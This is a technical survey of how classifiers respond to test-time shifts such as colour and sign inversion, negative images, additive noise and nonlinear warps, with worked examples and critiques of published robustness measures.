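Colored MNIST, a well-known test introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is designed so that a classifier relying on colour scores below chance. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is also coloured red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), green digits have a 90% chance of being labelled "5 to 9" in one training group, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test set. Swapping red and green in images like those in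 the first training group would produce the test set's relation between colour and label, so the test amounts to a sign inversion of the colour feature.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that an ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in the training groups and 17.1% in the test set. A rule that used only colour would score 85% and 10%, so the network had evidently relied mainly on colour. A test accuracy of 50% would have shown this less clearly.

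### Symmetric classifiers and decision trees

Some classifiers give the same prediction for z and −z. One example is a rule that flags patients whose temperature is more than two standard deviations above or below average. Another is a classifier that predicts the sign of the product z₁z₂. Its predictions stay the same when both features change sign, but all reverse when only one does.

In an image, either inversion reverses the sign of the brightness difference between two neighbouring pixels but not its size. A classifier that used only the size of these differences would recognise an inverted image as accurately as the original. Convolutional networks usually lack this symmetry. Many replace negative filter outputs with zero, so a filter that outputs a positive value for a bright stroke on a dark background may output zero for a dark stroke on a bright one.

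A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. If a split originally sends an example to the right when z > t, after inversion it does so when −z > t, which means z < −t. Examples between −t and t still go the same way as before. For a bell-shaped feature and a threshold one standard deviation from the mean, 68% of examples fall in this range. A tree can therefore keep many of its predictions where a linear rule would reverse them all.

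The two inversions also affect decision trees differently. If a tree splits an MNIST pixel at a brightness of 0.5, intensity inversion moves black pixels above the threshold and white pixels below it. Sign inversion leaves no pixel brighter than 0.261, so every pixel falls below the threshold. A tree whose thresholds are all above 0.261 then gives the same prediction for every image, and its accuracy is close to 10%.

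### Whether an inverted example keeps its label

A photographic negative of a 7 is still a 7, because a digit's identity depends on its shape. *AutoAugment* (2018) searches for useful alterations of training images, and inversion was among those it chose most often for photographs of house numbers. The paper's explanation is that a number's exact colour matters less than its contrast with the background. The method almost never chose inversion for CIFAR-10, whose images show animals and vehicles.

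In a table, by contrast, whether a measurement is high or low usually carries the meaning. Malignant tumours tend to have larger cell nuclei than benign ones. Sign inversion turns a row with very large nuclei into one with very small nuclei, which describes a different patient, probably one with a benign tumour. If the row keeps its old label, a sensible prediction can be counted as an error, as after a shuffle. Inversion can also produce impossible values. The largest average nuclear area in Breast Cancer Wisconsin is about 2,500 and the mean is about 655, so the inverted area is roughly −1,190.

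In the four-feature example, inverted positives have the same distribution as ordinary negatives, so any classifier with a clean accuracy of a scores 1 − a after inversion. This holds for trees and neural networks as well as linear rules. A one-split tree that predicts the positive class when x₁ > 1 drops from 92.0% to 8.0%, even though some of its predictions stay the same. A symmetric classifier stays at 50%. The test cannot identify a robust classifier because higher clean accuracy always means lower accuracy after inversion.

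Sign inversion is easier to defend when it imitates a recording fault, such as a sensor wired backwards or a questionnaire in which 1 means "strongly agree" one year and "strongly disagree" the next. The original label is still correct in these cases, but the values have to be reflected about the right point. Reversing a scale from 1 to 5 replaces x with 6 − x, which reflects it about 3 regardless of the mean answer.

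### Neural networks on negative images

Most experiments on inversion use images. Hosseini and Poovendran (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks Do Not Recognize Negative Images*, trained a small convolutional network on ordinary MNIST digits. Its accuracy was 99.20% on the test images and 6.68% on negatives of the training images. The accuracy of a similar network for German traffic signs fell from 95.63% to 4.39%. They described this as random classification and suggested that such networks might only memorise their inputs. On MNIST, however, 6.68% is clearly below the 10% expected from guessing, and there were too many images for chance to explain the gap.

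Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) reached a milder conclusion in the final version of the work, *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*. They used different networks, took the negatives from the test images and added CIFAR-10. They also asked ten people to match ordinary and negative traffic signs to a chart of the classes, without telling them that some were negatives.

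| Classifier | Images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| LeNet-5, also trained on moved and mirrored digits | MNIST | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| 5-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| 9-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| 8-layer network | Traffic signs, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% |
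| 8-layer network | Traffic signs, grey | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| People | Traffic signs, colour | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| People | Traffic signs, grey | 98.00% | 96.41% |

The networks did best on negatives of CIFAR-10, although its ordinary images were the hardest for them. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to variety in the training set. Birds come in many colours, so a network must learn not to rely on colour, whereas examples of one traffic sign look much alike. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of colour variety. On MNIST, the network recognised some negatives and tended to label the others 4 or 6.

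An unsigned blog post, *Do Neural Nets Fail on Negative Images* (2017), tried to reproduce the first MNIST result from the description of the network. It reports 47.64% on negatives, compared with 6.68% in the original. The same network scored only 13.49% when the author replaced x by −x, which keeps the background black but makes the strokes negative. Both operations can be called "negating the image", but their scores differ by 34 points, which is a large gap even though these appear to be single runs.

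Across the three MNIST experiments without extra training images, clean accuracy differs by about a tenth of a percentage point and accuracy on negatives by 41 points. Ordinary training data probably leave a network's response to negatives largely undetermined. For example, a corner pixel is black in every MNIST training image, so in a fully connected network that receives raw pixels, its weight is multiplied by zero throughout training and the data never correct its random starting value. In a negative, the same weight is multiplied by 1. The effect is less direct in convolutional networks because they share weights across positions, but they have not been trained on large white areas either. A single figure for "accuracy on inverted MNIST" is therefore weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

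Some negatives are hard for people to recognise. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, tested recognition of ten celebrities from blurred greyscale photographs. Reversing the contrast lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 69.8% for people and from 96.7% to 24.2% for two convolutional networks. Reversal disrupts the shading and shadows that people use to recognise a face. The labels are still correct, but human performance is a lower standard here than for traffic signs. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that inversion may make labels incorrect in datasets with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet.

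### Training on inverted copies

Adding negatives to the training set is an obvious remedy for a classifier that fails on them. Hosseini and colleagues continued training networks on negatives alone after training them on ordinary images. Accuracy on negatives rose with the number of negatives, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. Training on both kinds together avoids this loss. Gowdra, Sinha and MacDonell (2020), in *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images*, trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on each image and its negative, then tested it on ordinary images. Accuracy barely changed on MNIST, from 99.41% to 99.35%, and rose from 80.65% to 83.81% on CIFAR-10. When trained only on negatives, the network scored 33.95% on ordinary MNIST digits, so the failure occurs in both directions.

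Training on inverted copies works for digits because a network can learn shapes that are the same in both versions, or use the background to tell which version it has received. A row in the four-feature example has no such shapes or background. If the training set contains every row and its fully inverted copy with the same label, the two classes have identical distributions and no classifier can beat 50% on the mixture. If the copies have only feature 1 inverted, that feature no longer helps, and the best rule uses feature 2 alone. This rule scores 84.1% on both versions, so shifted accuracy rises from 9.0% but clean accuracy falls from 98.7%. Training on inverted copies therefore makes sense only if the inversion occurs often enough in practice to justify the loss on clean data.

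There is also little reason to expect training on one type of alteration to protect against others. Training on moved and mirrored digits made LeNet-5 much worse on negatives, and Hosseini and colleagues saw similar results when they repeated the experiment. In *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations*, Tănăsescu (2026) used images made from the bytes of computer programs and trained networks on one type of alteration at a time (rotation, flips, and changes of brightness or contrast). The networks improved mostly on the type used in training.

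## Additive noise

Additive noise changes every feature value by a random amount. For each feature of each test example, the researcher draws an error e, usually from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the severity, and gives the classifier

x′ = x + e

in place of x. Noise of this kind imitates an imprecise instrument that reads slightly high for one sample and slightly low for the next, which makes the original labels easier to defend than after a shuffle or an inversion.

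In the four-feature example, the score of a noisy example is 2(x₁ + e₁) + (x₂ + e₂). Its mean in the positive class is still 5, because the errors average to zero, but its variance grows from 5 to 5 + 2²s² + s² = 5(1 + s²). The prediction is right when the score is above zero, so

shifted accuracy = Φ(5/√(5(1 + s²))) = Φ(√5/√(1 + s²)).

This gives an accuracy of 97.7% at s = 0.5, 94.3% at s = 1 and 84.1% at s = 2. As s grows, accuracy falls toward 50% but not below it, because the noise hides the signal without reversing it.

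Equal noise on all features widens both classes by the same amount in every direction and leaves their means in place. The sign of 2x₁ + x₂ therefore still gives the more likely class, and no other rule would do better on these noisy examples. Unlike the accuracy lost to column reordering, the accuracy lost here is entirely due to the noise removing information about the class.

### What a given severity means

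Tabular experiments often scale the noise added to raw values by each feature's standard deviation dⱼ, so that the error for feature j has standard deviation s·dⱼ. In the four-feature example, d₁ is √5 and d₂ is √2, so the variance of the score becomes 5 + s²(2²·5 + 2) = 5 + 22s². At s = 1 the accuracy is Φ(5/√27) = 83.2%, compared with 94.3% for unscaled noise. Scaling makes the noise stronger here because a feature that separates the classes well has a large standard deviation over both classes combined, and so receives more noise.

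The standard deviation can come from the training rows or the test rows. Wang and Li (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate*, use the training rows to test a method that combines several detectors of unusual table rows. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* scales its noise to the test rows, at seven severities from 0.01 to 2. On the four-feature example, accuracy would fall from 98.7% to 69.8% over that range. The choice of rows hardly matters for a large test set, but the paper's Ecoli test set has only 51 rows. For a roughly Gaussian feature, a standard deviation estimated from 51 rows has a standard error of about 10%, so a nominal severity of 1 could easily be 0.9 or 1.1. Training rows are also safer when a test combines several shifts, because if an earlier shift has doubled a feature's spread, noise scaled to the shifted rows doubles too.

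*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) adds a second setting, the probability p that any single value receives noise. Lowering p has much the same effect as lowering s. With unscaled noise of s = 1 and p = 50%, accuracy in the four-feature example averages about 96.5%, nearly the same as with s = 0.7 on every value. Two papers that both report "noise of 0.5" may therefore describe tests of quite different strength.

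Levene and Harris round the noisy values of discrete features, so that a count remains a whole number. Rounding removes nearly all weak noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 exceeds 0.5 in size only about 1% of the time, so about 99% of whole numbers return to their original value. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 32% change. A classifier can therefore look stable at low severities because few of its inputs have changed.

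Numeric noise cannot be added to a category such as "female". Levene and Harris leave categories unchanged because a different gender would alter the meaning of the whole row. Wang and Li change them in a separate test, replacing some with "unknown" or assigning others at random. Both approaches are reasonable, but if categories stay fixed, a table with many of them gets less noise than a purely numeric one at the same nominal severity.

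With images, the researcher has to decide whether to clip the noisy values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Without clipping, noise produces brightness values that no image contains. Clipping avoids this but weakens the noise and reduces contrast. About half of the black pixels return to 0 and the rest become brighter, so their average brightness rises by s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise before clipping. White pixels darken by the same amount. At s = 0.3, black pixels average 0.12 and white pixels 0.88. The standard deviation of the noise on these pixels falls to about 0.58s.

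Scaling also works differently on images. A corner pixel that is black in every MNIST image has a standard deviation of zero, so scaled noise leaves it black, whereas the unscaled noise in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* reaches the corners. A pixel with values between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so scaled noise with s = 1 adds at most 0.5 in brightness. The range of the pixel values also matters. *Uncertainty Gating* adds noise of up to 0.2 to photographs of tomato leaves whose values run from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to noise of up to 0.1 on MNIST's range of 0 to 1.

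### Random noise in many dimensions

A network can often classify an image that looks badly degraded by noise, yet an adversarial attack can change its prediction with an alteration too small to see. Geometry explains much of this difference. If a linear classifier has weights w on n features, adding a noise vector e with standard deviation s in each feature changes its score by w·e. This change has standard deviation s|w|, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. It does not depend on n, but the noise vector gets longer as n grows. Its typical length is s√n, since each of its n squared components averages s². An attacker who moves the example straight towards the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, needs a step of length only s to change the score by s|w|. Random noise has to be about √n times as long for the same effect, because nearly all of it runs parallel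 to the boundary.

With s = 1, noise in the four-feature example has a typical length of 2 and leaves accuracy at 94.3%. An attacker who moves every example by the same length towards the boundary reduces accuracy to Φ(√5 − 2) = 59.3%. Suppose each example had 780 more uninformative features, for a total of 784, as in an MNIST image. The typical length of the noise would rise from 2 to 28, but accuracy would stay at 94.3%, because the classifier gives the extra features no weight. An attack of length 28 would reduce accuracy to zero.

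Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a general version of this result. To change a linear classifier's prediction, a step in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of features. They also show that an attacker who can choose any direction within a random m-dimensional subspace needs a step only about √(d/m) times that distance. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so a small amount of choice lets much smaller noise change the prediction.

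The result for a single random direction gives only an order of magnitude. For two classes, the limits that hold with at least 70% probability run from about 0.3√d to 33√d. The range is this wide because a random direction may lie almost parallel to the boundary. For nonlinear classifiers, the proof also requires the boundary to be nearly flat, which Fawzi and colleagues measure by the largest ball that can touch the boundary without crossing it. Their experiments on deep image networks agreed well with the predicted distances, which suggests that those boundaries are fairly flat near real images. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) finds the same √d scaling for Gaussian noise and several kinds of uniform noise, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

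The same geometry makes it possible to estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. For a linear classifier that gets a fraction μ of an example's noisy copies wrong, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give this distance as

distance = −s·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An error rate of 1% at s = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so the two are similar. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes the typical length 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. A classifier can therefore be 99% accurate in noise that is plainly visible and still fail after a tiny, well-chosen change.

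Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise severity at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. For one ImageNet picture, the network mistook 0.1% of copies with noise of 0.08 for a miniature poodle, so the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189, and it found an error of another class at 0.024 when it could aim for any wrong class.

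A classical theorem on Gaussian distributions gives a related guarantee for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of those copies lie within −s·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest possible distance. Errors in noise therefore always imply adversarial errors near noisy copies, though the guarantee doesn't cover the clean image.

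### Training with noise

A common way to make a classifier more tolerant of noise is to add noise to the training examples. For a linear model trained on squared error, the effect has an exact form. Averaged over the noise, the error on one training example is

average of (y − w·(x + e))² = (y − w·x)² + s²|w|².

The second term penalises large weights, so training favours models that spread small weights over several features. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that weak noise has a similar effect on neural networks trained with squared error, where it acts as a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the inputs.

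Training with noise helps only if some other rule does better than the frozen rule on noisy examples. With equal noise on every feature of the four-feature example, it gains nothing because the frozen rule is already the best one. With scaled noise at s = 1, the variances within each class become 6 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2, and the best rule gives the two features equal weight. This rule scores 84.1% on noisy examples and 98.3% on clean ones, compared with 83.2% and 98.7% for the frozen rule. It recovers only about one point of the more than 15 lost to noise, because most of that loss comes from information that the noise has destroyed.

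Ford and colleagues trained networks on noisy images, drawing a new noise level between zero and a fixed limit each time. These networks tolerated more noise than ordinary ones, and their nearest errors lay further from the clean images. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, also improved both measures. It increased the distance to the nearest error more than noise training did, but improved noise tolerance less.

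*Uncertainty of Network Topology* concludes that weak training noise makes a network more robust and that strong noise may do harm. However, the noise in all four noisy training sets has the same standard deviation as in the test sets, 1/3, and only its mean differs, rising from 0.05 to 0.3, so the evidence concerns brightness more than noise. The experiment measures a detection rate, so it does not show whether the networks became more accurate on noisy images.

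### Error curves for five datasets

Levene and Harris measured the effect of noise on five datasets in much finer steps than most experiments use. They trained a fully connected network on each dataset, froze it, and raised the noise level s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, scaling the noise to each feature. For the three classification datasets, they repeated the test with noise on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the numeric values.

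| Dataset | Inputs | Inputs open to noise | Units in the hidden layers | Result without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 28 | 9 at most | 16, 8 | 85.3% accuracy |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 30 | 32, 16 | 97.2% accuracy |
| MNIST | 784 | 784 | 512, 256, 128 | 97.9% accuracy |
| Deaths from Cancer | 1 | 1 | 64, 32 | Mean squared error 10.2 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 1 | 1 | 64, 32 | Mean squared error 12.8 |

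The last two are regression datasets, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. One network predicts the US cancer death rate from the year, for 1990 to 2020. The other predicts the vaccination rate of each of 31 countries from its position in an ordered list. Each dataset has only 31 rows, so Levene and Harris tested these networks on the rows used for training and present them as proofs of concept. They held back a quarter of the rows for testing in Heart disease and Breast Cancer, and used 1,000 test images for MNIST.

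They measured error as the mean squared error for regression and as a form of the Brier score for classification. The Brier score compares the network's predicted probability p for each class k with a target y, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

error = (1/2n) Σᵢ Σₖ (yᵢₖ − pᵢₖ)².

A network that always gives the correct class a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that always gives a wrong class a probability of 1 scores 1. A network that gives every class the same probability scores 0.25 with two classes and 0.45 with ten.

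The error under noise depends on the random draw, so Levene and Harris drew the noise repeatedly at each severity. They report a 95% bound, the smallest value the error stays at or below with at least 95% probability. The bound accounts for the randomness of the noise for one trained network and one set of test rows, but not for variation from retraining the network or sampling new patients.

To compare datasets, they divided the bound by the error without noise, which gives a curve that starts at 1. They then fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

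f(s) = d + (a − d)·exp(−exp(−b(s − c))).

Here a is the upper limit, d is the lower limit, b sets how fast the curve rises, and c is the severity at which it is steepest. The curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when noise dominates the inputs. R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) was above 0.99 for every fit, but the fits are less reliable at the lowest severities. For example, the MNIST curve for noise on every pixel starts at about 0.63, although the true ratio without noise is 1.

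For classification, Levene and Harris recommend the "knee" of the curve, where its slow initial rise ends, as the limit of acceptable noise. The knee is hard to use as a common standard because, with noise on every value, the error on MNIST is 2.8 times the baseline at the knee, while the knee for Breast Cancer is at s = 0. The severity at which the bound reaches twice the baseline error is easier to compare. On Heart disease the bound never reaches that level, so the last column instead gives its ratio to the baseline error at full severity.

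| Share of values with noise | MNIST: s at twice the baseline | Breast Cancer: s at twice the baseline | Heart disease: ratio at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 1.60 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.94 |

On Breast Cancer, only the total amount of noise seems to matter. Multiplying the share by s² gives the average variance of the added noise, and the error doubles when this reaches 0.092 to 0.094, whatever the share. On MNIST, the error doubles at an average variance of 0.054 when the share is 25% and 0.023 when it is 100%. For the same average variance, weak noise on every pixel therefore did more harm than strong noise on a quarter of them, although the curve's poor fit at low severities may account for some of this difference.

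Heart disease looks the most robust in this table, but its network had an easier test because 19 of its 28 inputs encode categories, which received no noise. It also had the highest error before noise was added, which affects any measure that divides by this baseline.

### How normalisation changes the ranking

Levene and Harris do not rank the datasets by these ratios. They first remove the height of each curve by subtracting d and dividing by a − d, which leaves

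exp(−exp(−b(s − c))).

Every curve then rises towards 1. For each pair of datasets, they calculate the fraction of the range from s = 0 to s = 1 over which one curve lies below the other. A dataset's overall index is the average of its four fractions, and a high index is meant to indicate robustness. The index ranks Deaths from Cancer first, followed by Flu vaccination, Breast Cancer, Heart disease and MNIST.

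Recalculating the index from the published values of b and c reproduces Levene and Harris's results to within 0.002. The last two columns below are calculated from the fitted curves and baseline errors, with noise added to every numeric value. They are not rankings that Levene and Harris propose.

| Dataset | Published index | Error without noise | Bound at s = 1, as a multiple of that error | Bound at s = 1, as an error |
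|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Cancer | 0.987 | 10.2 | 93.5 | 953 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.663 | 12.8 | 52.2 | 670 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.404 | 0.020 | 5.2 | 0.105 |
| Heart disease | 0.276 | 0.106 | 1.9 | 0.205 |
| MNIST | 0.171 | 0.014 | 29.4 | 0.403 |

The index places Breast Cancer above Heart disease because their normalised curves cross at s = 0.33 and the Breast Cancer curve is lower from there to s = 1. This only means that Breast Cancer is further from its own upper limit, which is about 10 times its baseline error, compared with about 2.2 times for Heart disease. Ranking by the ratio to baseline reverses the order and puts Heart disease first among all five datasets.

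Breast Cancer again ranks first among the classification datasets by absolute error. With full noise, its network has an error bound of 0.105, about the same as the Heart disease network's error without noise. Calling the Heart disease network more robust would therefore make little sense from a patient's perspective.

The ratio to baseline error makes the Heart disease network look more robust because its baseline error is high. Assigning equal probabilities to both classes would give an error of 0.25, which is 2.4 times the baseline for Heart disease but 12 times the baseline for Breast Cancer. On MNIST, assigning equal probabilities to all ten classes would give an error 33 times the baseline. The upper limits of the fitted curves are close to these figures, at 2.2, 10.1 and 31.3. Much of the difference between the ratios therefore reflects how accurate each network was before noise was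 added.

Dividing each bound by the error of a classifier that assigns equal probability to every class avoids this problem. At s = 1, the bound is 42% of that error for Breast Cancer, 82% for Heart disease and 89% for MNIST. Breast Cancer is clearly the most robust of the three by this measure, even though all its inputs received noise. The published index also ranks it above the other two, but for an unrelated reason.

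The index is most misleading for Deaths from Cancer, which ranks highest even though its fitted error grows about ninetyfold. The fitted curve is steepest at s = 0.97 and has an upper limit of 242 times the baseline, so it has covered less than half of its rise at s = 1, which results in a high index score. In the original ratios, its error is the first of the five to double, at s = 0.055.

The noise also has little meaning in this dataset. The years from 1990 to 2020 have a standard deviation of about nine years, so s = 0.055 changes the year by about six months and s = 1 by about nine years. If a network receives 2004 instead of 1995 and correctly predicts the death rate for 2004, the prediction still counts as wrong because the label remains the rate for 1995. Most of the measured error may come from scoring reasonable predictions against the wrong year.

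## Nonlinear warping of values and images

A value warp replaces each feature value z with g(z), where g is a nonlinear function, and leaves every value in its own column. A spatial warp moves parts of an image to new positions and leaves their brightness roughly unchanged. Researchers can apply value warps to both tables and images, but spatial warps only work on features with positions, such as pixels.

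Four functions cover most of what a value warp can do:

- tanh(z), the hyperbolic tangent, hardly changes values near 0 and squeezes large ones towards −1 or 1, which it never reaches.
- The signed power, sign(z)·|z|^p, raises the size of a value to the power p and keeps its sign. With p = 2, 3 becomes 9 and −3 becomes −9.
- z + a·sin(wz) adds a wave of height a, so some values move up and others down, by at most |a|.
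- Gamma correction, x^γ, applies to brightness values between 0 and 1. It leaves black and white unchanged, and it darkens greys if γ is above 1 or brightens them if γ is below 1.

The last three have parameters that can serve as the severity. For tanh, a researcher can replace tanh(z) with tanh(sz)/s, which approaches z as s approaches 0.

A warp's effect on a classifier depends largely on whether it preserves the order of values. The hyperbolic tangent and any power with a positive exponent preserve it. The function z + a·sin(wz) has slope 1 + aw·cos(wz). Since the cosine ranges from −1 to 1, the slope is positive everywhere if |aw| is below 1. Above that limit, the function decreases in some places. With a = 0.5 and w = 4, for example, 0.4 becomes 0.90 but 1.0 becomes 0.62, so the two values change order.

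### How a warp moves a threshold

Suppose a classifier predicts the positive class when x is above a threshold t. After the warp, it does so when g(x) > t. If g is increasing, this is the same condition as

x > g⁻¹(t),

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g. On the original values, the frozen classifier therefore acts as if its threshold had moved from t to g⁻¹(t). Its prediction changes only for examples between these two points.

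The effect of a tanh warp on accuracy can depend on where a feature is centered. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, with means −1 and +1. The best threshold is 0, which gives a clean accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%. Applying tanh to the test values does not change their signs, so accuracy stays at 84.1%. If 1 is added to every value before training and testing, the means become 0 and 2, the best threshold becomes 1, and clean accuracy is still 84.1%. But tanh(x) is always below 1, so the classifier puts every warped example in the class with the lower mean, and accuracy falls to 50%.

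Between these two cases, the loss stays small until the threshold is close to 1. In each row below, the class means lie 1 below and 1 above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Threshold on the original values after tanh | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 84.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 80.4% |
| 0.99 | 2.65 | 62.6% |
| 1 | None | 50.0% |

Standardising before the warp prevents the collapse in this example, because the threshold equals the pooled mean of 1 and so becomes 0. It does not help if one class is rare. If only 10% of examples belong to the class with mean 2, the best threshold rises to 2.10, which becomes 1.63 after standardisation. Under tanh, the classifier then never predicts the rare class. Accuracy falls only from 93.0% to 90.0%, but the share of rare cases it detects falls from 46% to zero.

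Applying tanh to raw values is rarely sensible. A wine's alcohol content is around 13 and its proline value is in the hundreds, and tanh maps both to 1, within rounding error.

The threshold argument covers one feature at a time. A linear classifier adds its features after the warp has changed each of them, so its boundary can bend or tilt. For the signed power, the result in the four-feature example is exact. The warped rule predicts the positive class when

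2^(1/p)·x₁ + x₂ > 0,

so the warp only changes the relative weight of feature 1. With p = 3 the weight is 1.26 instead of 2, and accuracy is 98.6%. With p = 1/2 it is 4, and accuracy is 98.5%. No positive p lowers accuracy below 97.7%, the figure for feature 1 alone. Numerical integration for tanh gives 98.6%.

These losses are much smaller than the fall to 1.3% under sign inversion, but the example favours value warps because its classes are mirror images around 0, and both warps leave 0 in place and treat positive and negative values alike.

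### Retrained trees and frozen trees

Machine learning textbooks often describe decision trees as unaffected by increasing transformations of the features. This is nearly true of a tree trained on the transformed data. To choose a split, the learning algorithm compares the ways a threshold can divide the training examples, which depend only on the order of the values. *Ranking Perspective for Tree-based Methods with Applications to Symbolic Feature Selection* (2024) explains that a monotonic transformation preserves the ranks, so the new feature is equivalent to the old one for the tree. The algorithm finds the same divisions and stores warped thresholds for them. A tree retrained on sign-inverted data would also find these divisions, since reversing the order of the values doesn't change how a threshold can divide the examples.

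A frozen tree keeps its old thresholds. If it splits a standardised feature at 1.2, then every example goes to the lower side after tanh is applied. So even if retraining on the shifted data would leave a tree's predictions unchanged, that is no reason to expect the tree to be robust when only the test data are shifted.

Galili and Meilijson (2016) point out in *Splitting matters* that even the retrained tree can differ slightly on new examples. Many algorithms place the threshold midway between two neighbouring training values, so values of 1 and 3 give a threshold of 2. Squaring the values gives 1 and 9, with a midpoint of 5. This corresponds to 2.24 on the original scale, so a test value of 2.1 changes sides. Galili and Meilijson found that threshold placement can matter a good deal when few observations determine it, with misclassification reaching 9% for 10 observations and shrinking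 to 1% for 100. The deeper splits of a tree trained on 142 Wine rows are often based on so few examples.

### Warping the brightness of pixels

With γ = 2, gamma correction moves a brightness threshold of 0.5 to √0.5, or 0.71. This has little effect on MNIST because most pixels are almost black or almost white, and gamma correction barely changes those values. Only the grey edges of the strokes change noticeably, which makes the digits look slightly thinner.

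The pixel statistics show how small the change is. If pixels have mean m and standard deviation d, the mean of x² is m² + d², so squaring lowers the average brightness by

m − m² − d².

Gamma correction with an exponent of 2 lowers the mean brightness of MNIST, which has a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, by 0.019. *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* gives a mean of 0.4914 and a standard deviation of 0.247 for the red channel of CIFAR-10, where the same correction lowers mean brightness by 0.189, ten times as much. Keeping accuracy on gamma-corrected digits is therefore a much easier test for a classifier than keeping it on gamma-corrected photographs.

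Brightness warps can matter more when each pixel represents a measurement. Loza, Grijalva and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts*, turned table rows into images by six methods, several of which represent a feature's value as a pixel's brightness. They then altered the test images in 25 ways and averaged the predictions over the altered versions. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a dataset about who votes in US elections, most combinations scored between 0.80 and 0.90. Solarisation, which inverts every pixel brighter than 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, lowered the AUC to roughly 0.50 to 0.65 for several encodings.

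Loza and colleagues attribute such losses to nonlinear remapping, which breaks the link between brightness and feature size. They give histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values more evenly, as another example. Equalisation preserves the order of the values, but solarisation does not, since 200 becomes 55 and ends up below 100. They list solarisation, but not equalisation, among the individual techniques with the sharpest falls, so the loss of order may matter more than nonlinearity itself.

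The paper also reports that flips and rotations were more stable. The comparison is uneven because it averages five views for flips and rotations but uses a single view for solarisation. On the voting data, the results for flips and rotations also varied widely, from about 0.50 to 0.85.

### Elastic deformation step by step

The best-known nonlinear spatial warp comes from Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. They wanted to imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. Their method has four steps:

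1. For every pixel, draw a horizontal and a vertical displacement at random, each between −1 and 1.
2. Smooth the two sets of displacements with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation σ, so that neighbouring pixels move in similar directions.
3. Multiply all displacements by α, which sets the strength of the deformation.
4. For every pixel of the new image, follow its displacement to a point in the original image and copy the brightness found there.

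The point in step 4 usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Simard and colleagues give an example in which the displacement is 1.75 pixels to the right and half a pixel down. The two nearest pixels above that point have grey levels 3 and 7, and the two below have 5 and 9. Interpolating three quarters of the way across gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 for the upper pair and 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 for the lower pair. The new grey level is 7, halfway between these. Points outside the original image count as background.

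The smoothing width σ determines the kind of warp. With almost no smoothing, neighbouring pixels move independently and the digit breaks up. With moderate smoothing, strokes bend and stretch. With very heavy smoothing, all pixels move together and the warp becomes a translation.

Smoothing also shrinks the displacements, because it averages random numbers that tend to cancel. The random draws have a standard deviation of 0.58, and smoothing divides this by about 3.5σ. Without further normalisation, the typical displacement in each direction is therefore about 0.16·α/σ pixels. Simard and colleagues got their best results with σ = 4 and α = 34 on images 29 pixels wide, which gives a typical displacement of about 1.4 pixels.

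The severity of an elastic distortion depends on σ as well as α, and programs may also measure displacement in different units. PyTorch's widely used *ElasticTransform* defaults to α = 50 and σ = 5. Readers can judge severity more easily from the typical displacement in pixels than from α alone.

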